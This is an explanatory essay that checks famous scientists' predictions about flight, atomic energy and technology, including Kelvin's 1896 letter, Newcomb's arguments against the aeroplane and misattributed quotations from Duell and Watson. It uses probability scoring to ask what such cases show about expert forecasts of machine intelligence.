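# Famous scientists' predictions about flight, atomic energy and machine intelligence, and what they show about expert forecasting

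## Which predictions are at issue, and how can they be judged?

The British physicist and engineer Lord Kelvin wrote in December 1896 that he had no faith in flying machines, and the Wright brothers flew one seven years later. In 1939 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium at about one in ten, and in 1942 he produced one in Chicago, in the first nuclear reactor. Writers on artificial intelligence quote these remarks because they seem to bear on how far to believe a distinguished researcher who says that machines will not match human thinking for many decades, or ever.

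Kelvin's remark was about flight and Fermi's was about fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The other commonly cited predictions also concern aircraft and atoms, so using them to draw conclusions about AI is arguing by analogy. Scientists have made forecasts about thinking machines since the nineteenth century, and those are more direct evidence of how well experts predict AI.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017), a writer on the risks of AI, openly compares these predictions with forecasts about artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew, and that in 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He argues that if people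 at the front of the work could not see success two or three years ahead, scientists further back have even less chance. He grants that some people who said "decades" were right, but he thinks "I don't see how to do it" feels the same to the person saying it whether success is fifty years away or two, so an outsider who hears it learns little about the date. Aaronson mentions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the later book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that they too look to the Wright brothers for lessons.

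History supports such an argument only if the scientists said what people quote and their cases are typical. It is doubtful that the cases are typical, because people collect bad predictions for being striking, a distortion that statisticians call selection bias. The quotations can be looked up, and the record does not support several of the popular ones.

### The original words

The most famous sentence on flight attributed to Kelvin, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", has no known authentic source. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*, a list of fifty-five quotations, most with references, marks it as a misquotation but notes that it is consistent with doubts Kelvin did express.

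The surviving source is a three-sentence letter that Kelvin wrote on 8 December 1896, declining to join the Aeronautical Society in London. The society was close to collapse, with a few dozen members at most and five guineas in hand, and its new honorary secretary, the army officer B. F. S. Baden-Powell, had written to leading scientists and public figures inviting them to join. Kelvin replied that he had no faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning. Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*, published in the society's journal in January 1956, reproduces the letter in facsimile and in transcription, so the wording is beyond dispute. Kelvin was privately stating what he expected, and he did not say that physics rules out other kinds of flight. The false sentence therefore exaggerates an opinion he really held, and someone who quotes it is right that he was sceptical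 but misstates what he claimed.

Reputable sources repeat the false sentence. The University of St Andrews' *William Thomson* page of quotations labels it "Speaking in 1895", with no further reference, and places it directly above an extract from the genuine letter. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) gives the same sentence and year, next to a remark, dated 1883, that X-rays would prove a hoax. Wilhelm Röntgen did not discover X-rays until 1895. The wrong date suggests that whoever compiled the list was not working from a document, though it does not prove that Kelvin never said such a thing.

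Authors misreport Kelvin even where a full text exists. In 1900 he gave a lecture on two "clouds" over the physics of his day. In *Kelvin clouds*, Passon searched popular science books and textbooks for quotations from the lecture and found thirteen, all inaccurate in some way.

The line "Everything that can be invented has been invented" is a worse case, because Charles Duell, the United States Commissioner of Patents usually credited with it in 1899, believed nearly the opposite. Samuel Sass (1989), a retired General Electric librarian, traced the quotation in *A Patently False Patent Myth*. He had seen it in the TRW Corporation's magazine advertisements in 1985 and asked the company's advertising manager for the primary source. The manager referred him to two books. In *The Experts Speak* (1984), Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky present the sentence as part of Duell's report to President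 McKinley, but their endnote cites only the other book, *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), by Chris Morgan and David Langford. That book, the earliest source Sass found, does not name the official and offers no documentation.

Sass read Duell's actual report for 1899, which is a few pages long. In it, Duell counted 435 patents in 1837 and 25,527 in 1899, and he asked Congress to help improve the patent system. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, adds a 1902 remark in which Duell expected the new century's inventions to make all earlier ones look insignificant. Popik's source for that remark is secondhand, so it needs checking too.

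An older version of the story may come from another commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who told Congress in 1843 that the yearly advance of the arts seemed to announce "that period when human improvement must end". Eber Jeffery, who investigated the tale in 1940, found that Ellsworth was being rhetorical, since the same report listed fields in which he expected more patents. Conversable Economist's *Exonerating Henry Ellsworth and Charles Duell, Former U.S. Commissioners of Patents* (2015) makes the same defence. Corrections of the story can also pick up errors as they are repeated. This one calls Samuel Sass "Stephen" and places him at General Motors instead of General Electric.

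The most famous bad forecast about computers has a real but much smaller forecast behind it. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for about five computers." Sources disagree about which Watson this was. The IEEE Computer Society attributes the line to the father but calls it "probably apocryphal", and Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports the doubts of Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about him. Fred Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, attributes it in *Our Daily Bleg* to the son, Thomas J. Watson Jr., and includes IBM's own explanation. On 28 April 1953 the younger Watson told IBM's stockholders that the company had taken the plans for one model, the IBM 701, to some twenty firms, expecting five orders, and had come home with eighteen. That forecast was too low by a factor of more than three, but it concerned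 only one machine and some twenty potential customers.

The earliest printing of the "world market" version that Shapiro had found was in *Facts and Fallacies*, the same 1981 book beyond which Sass could not trace the Duell sentence. Morgan and Langford may not have invented either quotation, and Shapiro was asking his readers for earlier examples of his. But many of the popular stories of expert blunders may depend on this one unsourced compilation. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015), also a second-hand source, suggests that the remark about five computers originated instead with Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In 1946 he reportedly thought it "very possible" that one machine would suffice for the whole country.

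Quotations in serious argument need the same care. Yudkowsky attributes a second remark to Fermi, that usable power from fission was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but admits that he did not keep the citation. The remark should not count as evidence until somebody finds it.

### What the speaker was claiming

Even an authentic quotation needs careful reading, because impossibility claims and timing claims are judged differently. An impossibility claim is that something cannot be done, either at all or with known means, and a timing claim is about when it will be done. One success refutes a claim that something cannot be done at all, but a timing claim can be wrong by a little or a lot, in either direction. Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years was a timing claim, and it was forty-eight years too long.

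Popular retellings tend to turn doubts about when or how something will happen into claims that it is impossible, and Kelvin's case may be an example. A contributor to the Straight Dope forum thread *What was the context of Lord Kelvin's infamous statement about flying machines?* quotes a remark in which Kelvin expects somebody to invent a flying machine without a balloon some day, but thinks the day "a long way off". If he said that, he thought such a machine was possible and was making a claim about timing. The contributor cites a volume and page of a biography, but the quotation still needs to be checked against the book.

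A prediction's conditions matter as much as its verb. Kelvin makes an exception for balloons in the 1896 letter. In another remark from the thread, which its contributor traces to the *New York Times* of April 1902, he denies that steerable balloons will ever have commercial value. That is a judgment about business and leaves open whether they can fly. Fermi's untraced fifty-year forecast applies only if fission power is physically possible. If it had turned out to be impossible, nobody could have counted the forecast as wrong.

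It also matters whether the speaker was a specialist in the subject, meaning that he had done research in it and had to correct his views in light of the results. Kelvin's field was physics, above all heat and electricity, and in his letter he refers to flying experiments as things "we hear of". Fermi was judging a question in nuclear physics that he was working on himself. His estimate is therefore evidence about how specialists forecast, while Kelvin's letter is evidence about how eminent scientists judge fields outside their own. Lists of bad predictions mix the two kinds, and add predictions by patent officials and company heads who were not scientists.

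Readers can also easily blame a forecaster for ignoring what nobody yet knew. Yudkowsky writes that Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed net energy "from atomic fission" as moonshine in 1933. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not discover fission until December 1938, so Rutherford could not have been judging it. The fair test is whether he reasoned well from the experiments he had, since a forecaster can reason well and still be wrong, or be right by luck. Yudkowsky's slip is small, and he himself explains well why people make it. Readers who know the outcome, he points out, also know which signs mattered, while people at the time saw those signs among many others and could not tell them apart.

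### Scoring forecasts that carry a number

Unlike Kelvin's letter, Fermi's estimate includes a probability. Probabilistic forecasts can be scored if there are enough of them.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten possible inventions a 10 per cent chance of arriving within five years. If one of them arrives in that time, his forecasts match the outcome exactly. That arrival does not show that he was wrong, because his forecasts implied that about one of the ten would arrive.

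The Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, puts a number on accuracy. For a single forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score for total confidence in the wrong answer. The table works this out for four forecasters who each give the same probability to all ten inventions, when one of the ten arrives.

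| Probability given to each | Score for an invention that fails to arrive | Score for the one that arrives | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("impossible") | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 10 per cent forecaster does best of the four, but the one who called everything impossible comes close behind. When most of the inventions on a list fail to arrive, calling them all impossible scores quite well, because it is wrong only about the one that everybody later remembers. Besides calibration, skill includes telling likely inventions from unlikely ones. A forecaster who gave 60 per cent to the invention that arrived and 5 per cent to each of the others would average about 0.02.

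Ten forecasts are also so few that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes look poorly calibrated. If ten inventions are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, exactly one will arrive only 39 per cent of the time, and three or more will arrive about 7 per cent of the time.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score badly on a single forecast. Fermi gave 10 per cent to an event that happened, which scores 0.81, but such a forecaster would get that score on one in ten of the forecasts he makes at that level. To learn whether Fermi was too pessimistic, we would need to know what else he gave 10 per cent and how those things turned out. Kelvin stated no probability. His score is 1.00 if his lack of faith meant zero and 0.90 if it meant 5 per cent. His letter doesn't show which he meant, so any verdict on him has to rest on his reasons.

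## Why did Kelvin and Newcomb doubt the flying machine?

Kelvin gave almost no reasons for his opinion of flight, but Simon Newcomb, an internationally known American astronomer and mathematician, gave many in two magazine articles arguing against the man-carrying aeroplane, in 1901 and 1903. Much of his case was arithmetic, so a reader can still check which parts were right and which were wrong.

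### Kelvin's letter

In December 1896, Kelvin wrote to Baden-Powell to decline membership of the Aeronautical Society. Nobody had asked him for a scientific opinion. In Pritchard's transcription, he writes that Baden-Powell's work with kites had greatly interested him, but that he has no faith in anything but balloons and expects no good results from the trials he hears of. He doesn't say which trials he means, and he doesn't mention weight, engines or balance.

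Kelvin could praise Baden-Powell's kites and still doubt the aeroplane, because the kites had solved only part of the problem. In January 1894, at Pirbright Camp, Baden-Powell lifted a man with a kite 36 feet high and about 500 square feet in area. In September 1895, in a very light breeze, he and two others went up some 50 feet in front of the British Association, the country's main scientific meeting. A kite is heavier than air, and the wind holds it up much as it holds up a wing, so the experiments showed that a surface of manageable size could carry a person. They did not test engines, or steering without a rope. Kelvin did not say which of the remaining problems he thought hopeless.

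Kelvin may have said more about flight in April 1902, since a forum contributor traced his remark about steerable balloons to that month. The Spectator (1902) confirms that he was in New York then and reports a speech of 22 April in which he was hopeful about wireless telegraphy across the oceans, but its note does not mention flight. The visit makes a newspaper interview about flight plausible but does not establish what he said in one, so the letter is the statement to rely on.

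### Newcomb's argument

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, Newcomb declined to answer yes or no. If he said no, he wrote, people would accuse him of setting limits to invention and remind him of philosophers who had wrongly declared things impossible. He replied that a wise man asked to imagine the future a hundred years earlier would have named the flying machine, but not the steamship, the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. Inventors' success with things nobody had dreamed of, he argued, did not make an old, much-attempted dream more likely to come true. He gave the example of squaring the circle, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

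Newcomb's argument is reasonable as a warning against easy optimism. His comparison with geometry is weaker, because mathematicians had a proof of impossibility and he had none for flight.

He set about it by elimination. Unless someone learned to control gravity, a flying vehicle had to float like a balloon or support itself on wings. A floating vehicle would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same load, and would meet a hundred times the resistance, so he did not expect it to carry ordinary passengers or freight. That left wings, and here he relied on a rule about size:

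1. Take a flying machine and build a copy twice as large in every dimension. Its weight grows with its volume, so it is eight times as heavy.
2. Its wings grow only with their surface, so they have four times the area. Each square foot must now hold up twice the weight.
3. The larger engine has more than four times the power of the smaller one but less than eight times, so it too falls behind the weight.
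4. Making the parts thinner would save weight, but the machine would lose strength.
5. The smallest possible flying machine will therefore succeed first, and larger ones will be steadily harder to build.

Newcomb thought animals confirmed the rule. Most flying creatures are insects, and the largest, the condor, weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to take off after a heavy meal. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying even one man from place to place at will would require "some new metal or some new force".

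Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after a man-carrying machine built by Samuel Langley, the astronomer who headed the Smithsonian Institution, failed on its first trial. A newspaper digest of the article, *The Prospects for Flying*, shows that the rule about size was again its main argument. Newcomb illustrated the rule with a tiny flyer that can carry a button round a room. When its inventor doubles it, the copy can lift two or three buttons but not more than four, which raises the question of how many more times he can double it before it stops flying.

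Beaty's *Re: Newcomb's paper* (1999), a message to a physics mailing list, quotes two other objections from the same article. The first is that a machine has to carry a man, about 150 pounds of dead weight, whereas a bird carries its own brain. The second is that only speed keeps an aeroplane up, so it begins to fall once it slows down, and Newcomb could not see how the pilot could land without wrecking it.

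### His hedges, and how they shrank

Newcomb was more careful than the quotations suggest. His impossibility claim was limited to known means. He doubted machines made with existing materials and power sources, but allowed that new discoveries might change everything. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* gives two of his qualifications from October 1903. He did not claim that failure was "a necessary conclusion from any past experience", and he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. According to the same page, the harsher line often credited to him, that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source.

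Newcomb reprinted the essay in 1906 in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He explains in the preface that most of the essay comes from *The Independent* and part from *McClure's*. By then the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, though many people still doubted the reports. Newcomb's wording had become more confident. In Project Gutenberg's text of the book, he replaces "quite likely" with "not impossible", and where he had written "I do think" that success must await a different kind of progress, he now writes that this is "quite clear to me".

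Newcomb's most quoted sentence also appears in the 1906 book, on page 345 according to Today in Science History. He wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances, and he considered this about as completely demonstrated as anything can be. The Wrights' flights in December 1903 did not contradict his claim about long distances, because the longest lasted less than a minute, but later flights did. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) contrasted the sentence with a journey by way of Chicago in a machine of metal, wood and canvas, and asked what Newcomb would have said had he lived to see it.

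### What the scaling rule really demands

Newcomb's rule about weight and surface is correct, and engineers still use it. His mistake was to treat wing area as the only thing that determines lift. For a wing of a given shape, held at a given angle in level flight,

*W* = *k* × *S* × *v*²

where *W* is the weight the wing supports, *S* its area, *v* its speed through the air and *k* a number that depends on the air and on the wing's shape and angle. If the larger machine flies no faster than the smaller one, its wings carry only four times the load, as Newcomb said. But it can fly faster.

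When every dimension doubles, *W* is eight times as large and *S* four times, so *v*² must double. The speed therefore rises by about 41 per cent, a factor of √2. Power is the air's resistance multiplied by speed. In a scaled copy the resistance stays roughly the same fraction of the weight, so the power needed for each pound also rises by about 41 per cent. With eight times the weight, the copy needs about 11.3 times the power of the original.

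Newcomb expected the doubled engine to give less than eight times the power. He was right that, if so, an enlarged copy of a machine that only just flies will not fly. But the shortfall depends on the engine, and an engineer can reduce it with a lighter engine, larger wings or a cleaner shape.

If an inventor enlarged the button-carrying toy from one ounce to 750 pounds, about the weight of the Wrights' 1903 machine with its pilot, it would be 12,000 times as heavy and about 23 times as long. To fly, it would need 4.8 times the speed and 4.8 times the power per pound. If the toy flew at 10 miles an hour, the large version would have to reach 48. These requirements were hard for an engine builder to meet in 1903, but they did not rule out flight, and Newcomb never calculated them.

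Newcomb's scaling argument left out speed, although he knew that it affects lift. In the 1906 version he explains that a plane tilted at any given angle will bear any required weight if it moves fast enough, and his worry about stopping depends on the same fact. He also accepted a point from Alexander Graham Bell, who had argued that a builder could avoid the scaling law by changing the design, in effect combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said that his law compared only machines built on the same model. With that restriction, the law no longer supports his conclusion, because a man-carrying machine did not have to be an enlarged copy of a small one.

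The machines built by the end of 1903 make a better test. Octave Chanute, a retired American engineer who had spent years on gliders, surveyed them in *The Popular Science Monthly* of March 1904. Chanute (1904) gives figures for the steam-driven machines of Hiram Maxim, inventor of the Maxim gun, and Clément Ader, a French electrical inventor. The Wrights had not yet published their figures, so the table uses the usual modern ones for their machine, the *Flyer*, with its pilot aboard.

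| Machine | Weight (lb) | Wing area (sq ft) | Horsepower | Pounds per sq ft | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 363 | 2.0 | 22 |
| Ader, 1897 | 1,100 | 270 | 40 | 4.1 | 27 |
| Wright *Flyer*, 1903 | about 750 | 510 | 12 | 1.5 | about 62 |

The Wrights had by far the least power for their weight. Maxim had nearly three times as much per pound, and at 36 miles an hour the air carried his machine's whole weight. On its last test, it pulled so hard against the rails meant to hold it down that it tore up about a hundred feet of track. The *Flyer* averaged 31 miles an hour through the air, according to Orville Wright's telegram, reproduced in *The Achievement of Flight*. Each square foot of Maxim's wings carried about 36 per cent more weight than the *Flyer*'s, which by the formula requires about 17 per cent more speed, or 36 miles an hour. The close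 match with Maxim's actual speed is partly luck, since the wings differed in shape, but it shows that a machine more than ten times as heavy needed only a little more speed if it had enough wing.

Engines had therefore been good enough for some time. Beaty recalled an article that attributed Newcomb's error mainly to his failure to foresee light petrol engines. According to the article, even an efficient steam engine would have been enough after a few other corrections. Beaty gave no reference, but Chanute's figures support this. Ader's steam engine weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower, while the Wrights' petrol engine weighed roughly 15.

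### Stopping, falling and the new metal

Newcomb gave the example of a flat plane ten feet square, which he thought could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, and he imagined the pilot rushing through the air at that speed. If the man weighs 150 pounds and the plane's own weight is ignored, each square foot carries 1.5 pounds. The *Flyer*'s wings carried almost exactly the same load per square foot at 45 feet a second. They could do so because they were curved and met the air at a steeper angle, which gives far more lift than the flat, very slightly tilted surface Newcomb had in mind. The Wrights also took off and landed facing a wind of 21 miles an hour, so they crossed the ground at about ten miles an hour.

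He was also wrong that a machine would drop "like a wounded bird" if its engine failed. An aeroplane without power glides, trading height for speed, and people had been gliding for years. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had reportedly made more than 2,000 flights from hillsides by 1896 in machines without engines. Langley's unmanned steam models flew about three-quarters of a mile in the same year, and Chanute notes that they came down safely each time, fit to fly again. The results of these experiments were enough to answer Newcomb's objection, and they were already five years old when he wrote for *McClure's*. Flying was certainly dangerous, but for reasons other than engine failure. A gust upset Lilienthal's glider and killed him in August 1896, and the English engineer Percy Pilcher died in 1899 when his own machine broke.

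Newcomb wanted a metal that, in a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so it would weigh about three tons in steel but only about 1.1 in aluminium, which manufacturers already sold. Aluminium was therefore nearly light enough, but no metal could be that stiff in so thin a sheet. The Wrights did not need a stiff sheet. They stretched cloth over two light wooden wings, one above the other, and braced them with struts and wires like the sides of a bridge, so that the structure was stiff although its parts were not. Newcomb mentions cloth and wire in the later essay but does not consider whether they remove the need for his metal.

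### A sceptic who revised his view

Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, reasoned from the size of birds before Newcomb did, in *The Popular Science Monthly* in November 1888. He argued that no flying animal weighs much more than about fifty pounds, and that an animal's body is a more effective machine than any people can hope to build, so an artificial flyer cannot exceed fifty pounds either. A machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds, so LeConte concluded that flight of this kind was physically impossible. His claim about animal bodies is the weak step, since muscle is not the best possible engine. The *Flyer* weighed about fifteen times his limit.

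In 1891 Langley published measurements of plates he had whirled through the air on a long rotating arm. He calculated from them that one horsepower could support some 200 pounds at about 45 miles an hour. This figure was far too high, because it neglected friction and the resistance of everything except the plate, and the *Flyer* managed less than a third of it. But the measurements were experimental evidence against a low natural limit. LeConte took them seriously, and in 1894 he withdrew part of his claim in the same magazine. He was no more a specialist in flight than Newcomb, and he had made a cruder argument just as strongly, but he changed his mind in response to measurements, while Newcomb's language grew firmer between 1903 and 1906.

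Newspapers could be much more extreme than either man. On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's failure, the *New York Times* printed an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". It compared invention with the slow evolution of birds' wings and suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years, if they could overcome the relation between weight and strength in materials. The Wrights flew ten weeks later. The figure was more a joke than a forecast, but the editorial raised the same doubt about materials that Newcomb had raised in *McClure's*.

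### What the optimists knew

Most of the people who expected success had been building models or gliders. Langley had built models, and Chanute had directed experiments with man-carrying gliders since June 1896. Chanute reports several thousand glides without an accident in three of his six machines. Lilienthal had kept his balance by shifting his body, whereas Chanute tried to make the wings move. By 1904 Chanute could explain that the full-sized machines of Maxim, Ader and Langley had failed because they were not stable enough and nobody had learned to control them before adding an engine.

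Wilbur Wright had already said much the same in Chicago in September 1901, the month Newcomb's article appeared in *McClure's*. In his lecture, reprinted by HackerNoon as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he took it as settled that men could build wings able to carry an engine and its operator, and engines light enough to drive them. The remaining problem was balancing and steering, and once someone had solved it, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Newcomb thought wings and engines were the great obstacle and said hardly anything about balance. He treated the pilot as 150 pounds of dead weight. The Wrights spent three years learning to fly, making thousands of glides before they fitted a motor.

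Langley's full-sized machine failed again on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Chanute blamed the launching gear, but he also judged from newspaper photographs that the machine was an enlargement of the 1896 models, which "necessarily, would make it very frail". He remarked that a design for a ten-foot bridge will not do for a span of a hundred feet. This part of Newcomb's rule was sound, and it seems to have applied to Langley, the one prominent builder who had enlarged a successful model.

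Baden-Powell's record is mixed too. In an April 1897 article, four months after Kelvin's letter, he predicted that aerial navigation would "very probably form a prominent feature in the next great war", and he asked what Londoners would say when a hostile craft carrying dynamite hovered over St Paul's. The engineer John Lienhard, in his University of Houston radio essay *Baden Baden-Powell*, calls this prescient and connects it with the bombing of London in the Second World War. But the craft Baden-Powell described was an "aerostat", a balloon or airship, and Kelvin had made an exception for ballooning. Lienhard omits that exception when he quotes the letter, which makes the two men seem further apart than they were. Baden-Powell had also told a military audience in 1895 that kites would replace balloons for observation. Every speaker disagreed with him, and armies still used observation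 balloons throughout the First World War.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Even Wilbur Wright was pessimistic about flight for a few weeks. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. This was seven years later, at a celebration of his own success, so the occasion may have influenced the exact number he gave. In later testimony, he recalled predicting that men would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. He did not call flight impossible in either version.

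The Wright brothers were pessimistic in 1901 because their new glider had performed badly that summer at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. It gave only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and it turned in ways they did not understand. They went home half inclined to give up. In the Chicago lecture a few weeks later, Wilbur could still name balance and steering as the one serious difficulty left, but he had no idea how long it would take to solve.

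That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of many miniature wings. They used their measurements to design their 1902 glider, which flew well, and they had a powered machine by the end of 1903. The fifty-year estimate was based on one bad season and on calculations that they corrected within months. Wilbur told his French audience that the episode had made him distrust himself and avoid predictions ever since.

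## How good was Kelvin's record as a whole?

Kelvin kept making predictions into old age, and by the 1890s reporters sought them out. Besides his letter about flying machines, his record covers telegraph cables, power stations, radio and the age of the Earth. Parts of it survive only in newspapers, but it is still the best available check on whether the letter was typical.

### The Atlantic telegraph

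Kelvin, who was William Thomson until he became a peer in 1892, made his first important forecast in October 1854, when he was thirty. Signals through the new undersea cables were arriving late and blurred. The physicist Michael Faraday had explained why in general terms. The copper wire, its insulation and the surrounding sea together store electric charge, so a pulse has to charge the cable as well as travel along it. Lindley's biography *Degrees Kelvin* (2004) describes how Kelvin worked out the mathematics in a letter to his friend George Stokes, without Faraday's paper at hand. Two days later he added calculations on whether a telegraph to America was feasible.

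He found that the delay grows with the square of the cable's length. A cable twice as long has twice the resistance and stores twice the charge, so a signal takes four times as long to build up at the far end. The cable laid from Dover to Ostend in 1853 was 70 miles long, and a 2,000-mile cable of the same make would have about 800 times the delay. According to Europhysics News (2004), an Atlantic line would then be too slow to pay for itself. Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon turned electrical experimenter, announced that his own tests contradicted the law, which he called "a fiction of the schools". The Atlantic Telegraph Company was delighted and made him its electrician in October 1856.

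Kelvin did not think the project hopeless. In his theory, thicker copper and thicker insulation both shorten the delay. He calculated the obstacles for the company and then joined its board, according to Linda Hall Library's *William Thomson, Lord Kelvin*. The first cable failed in September 1858 after a month of what *Imperial Science* (2021) calls fitful service. Whitehouse had driven it with very high voltages, which hastened its failure by burning through weak spots in the insulation. According to ETHW, a history of engineering, Whitehouse had secretly replaced his own receiver with a sensitive one of Kelvin's.

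That failure was a poor test of the law, since a cable with bad insulation would have failed whichever man was right. Better evidence is that engineers who accepted Kelvin's theory had two working cables across the Atlantic by 1866. *Submarine Telegraphy*, an article from that time, raises the question of how far the success came from luck and how far from real progress in knowledge. Kelvin's theory was good enough to build on, though Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph engineer, later worked out a fuller one.

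### Niagara and long-distance power

In 1879 Kelvin told a parliamentary committee that he "believed the Falls of Niagara would in the future be used" to produce light and mechanical power over a large area of North America. The first power plant at the Falls started up in 1895. Kelvin had chaired the international commission that endorsed its design, so he helped make his forecast come true.

He was much less sure how far the power could travel. A wire loses power in proportion to its resistance and to the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power, and so cuts the loss to a quarter. When Kelvin visited Niagara in August 1897, he estimated that 20,000 volts would carry power 300 miles with an acceptable loss, but he thought such voltages too dangerous. He told a Buffalo reporter that he would not advise manufacturers to settle more than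 ten miles from the falls, although Buffalo had been receiving power from Niagara since November 1896 through a line more than twenty miles long. The next day, in Toronto, he raised the limit to twenty or thirty miles.

By April 1902 he had become bolder. Tesla Universe's *America in the Lead* (1902), a newspaper report of a reception in New York, quotes him as hoping to live to see power sent over 300 miles at 40,000 volts. He said people had scoffed when he first talked of it fifteen years earlier. Engineers later routinely sent power that far, though at much higher voltages.

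Kelvin was wrong about how electric power would be sent over long distances. He preferred direct current, which flows one way, to alternating current, which reverses many times a second. A transformer, two coils of wire on one iron core, can raise an alternating voltage for transmission and lower it again for use in houses, but it cannot do this with direct current. The Niagara commission endorsed alternating current, but Kelvin never gave up his preference. In 1902 he suggested that the city of Rochester connect twenty direct-current generators of 2,000 volts each in a chain, and nobody built it. Lindley thinks Kelvin understood transformers perfectly well but let one calculation, about the cheapest and most efficient way to use copper, outweigh everything else. His preference was bad advice for Rochester in 1902, but it was not absurd, since engineers returned to direct current for some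 very long lines in the 1950s, using converters that Kelvin did not have.

Kelvin also expected industry to take all of Niagara's water. "I do not hope that our children's children will ever see the Niagara cataract," he said in 1897, and he meant it as good news. Thomas Edison disagreed because he thought sending electricity over long distances was unprofitable, according to the Edison Papers' summary of the Buffalo Times' *Edison Says No* (1901). Edison was right that the falls would survive, but long-distance transmission proved very profitable. The falls still run because the United States and Canada agreed by treaty to limit how much water the power stations take.

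### Wireless, wind and oxygen

In December 1901 Guglielmo Marconi reported that he had received a single letter of Morse code by radio across the Atlantic. Many people doubted him, but Kelvin believed him. "I think Marconi has got it," he told a Rochester reporter a few months later, and in New York he said that Marconi would undoubtedly circle the world with his system. Marconi opened a regular transatlantic service in October 1907, two months before Kelvin died. Kelvin's statements are hard to reconcile with the remark "Radio has no future", which popular lists attribute to him. His good judgment here is a little surprising, because he had never fully accepted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which explains radio waves, but he could see that the apparatus worked.

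His forecast about wind power is harder to score. *Startling Prediction of the World's Greatest Living Scientist* (1902), published under his name in the Sunday North American in May of that year, predicted that once the coal had run out, windmills would drive the world's machinery, ships would go back to sails, and farmers would grow fuel. The prose is more florid than Kelvin's usual style, so the newspaper may have had a hand in it. The forecast also applies only if the coal is exhausted and nobody finds an equally good fuel. Neither condition has been met, so the forecast has not failed, although anyone who wanted to make Kelvin look far-sighted could point to modern wind farms. The same article dismisses Niagara as "not so tremendous" in horsepower, which is odd because Kelvin had expected so much of it.

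The newspaper asked other experts to reply. Tesla agreed with Kelvin about wind, while Langley thought sunlight was a better prospect. Edison answered that South America's forests held enough wood for 50,000 years. Rear Admiral R. B. Bradford, who oversaw the US Navy's coaling stations, declined to make a prediction and pointed out that fifty years before the steam engine, nobody could have predicted the industry it made possible.

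In Toronto in 1897 Kelvin had named a different limit on power. He argued that if plants had released all the oxygen in the air and all ancient plants had turned into fuel, burning that fuel would use up the oxygen, and the world would run short of air before it ran short of coal. The calculation was ingenious, but it wrongly assumed that all ancient plants became fuel. Lindley points out that only a tiny fraction of vegetation ever became coal.

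The famous remark that X-rays were a hoax does not belong in Kelvin's record. Lindley mentions no talk of a hoax. He reports that Kelvin at first hoped the rays would be a kind of wave that his own theories allowed and Maxwell's did not, and that he readily gave up the idea when the evidence went against it.

### The age of the Earth

Kelvin's most consequential error was an inference about the past. It should not be counted with his technology forecasts, but he left a full account of his reasoning, which he seldom did for those forecasts. The question involved both heat and geology, and he was a leading authority on heat but not a geologist.

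Many geologists assumed that the Earth's age had no limit. In 1867 Kelvin asked one of them, Andrew Ramsay, whether geological history could have lasted 10 billion years, and Ramsay said yes. Kelvin thought an unlimited past broke the laws of thermodynamics, which he had helped to establish, because a body cannot have been steadily losing heat for ever. In *On Geological Dynamics*, his 1869 reply to the biologist T. H. Huxley, Kelvin complained that popular geology stood in "direct opposition to the principles of Natural Philosophy".

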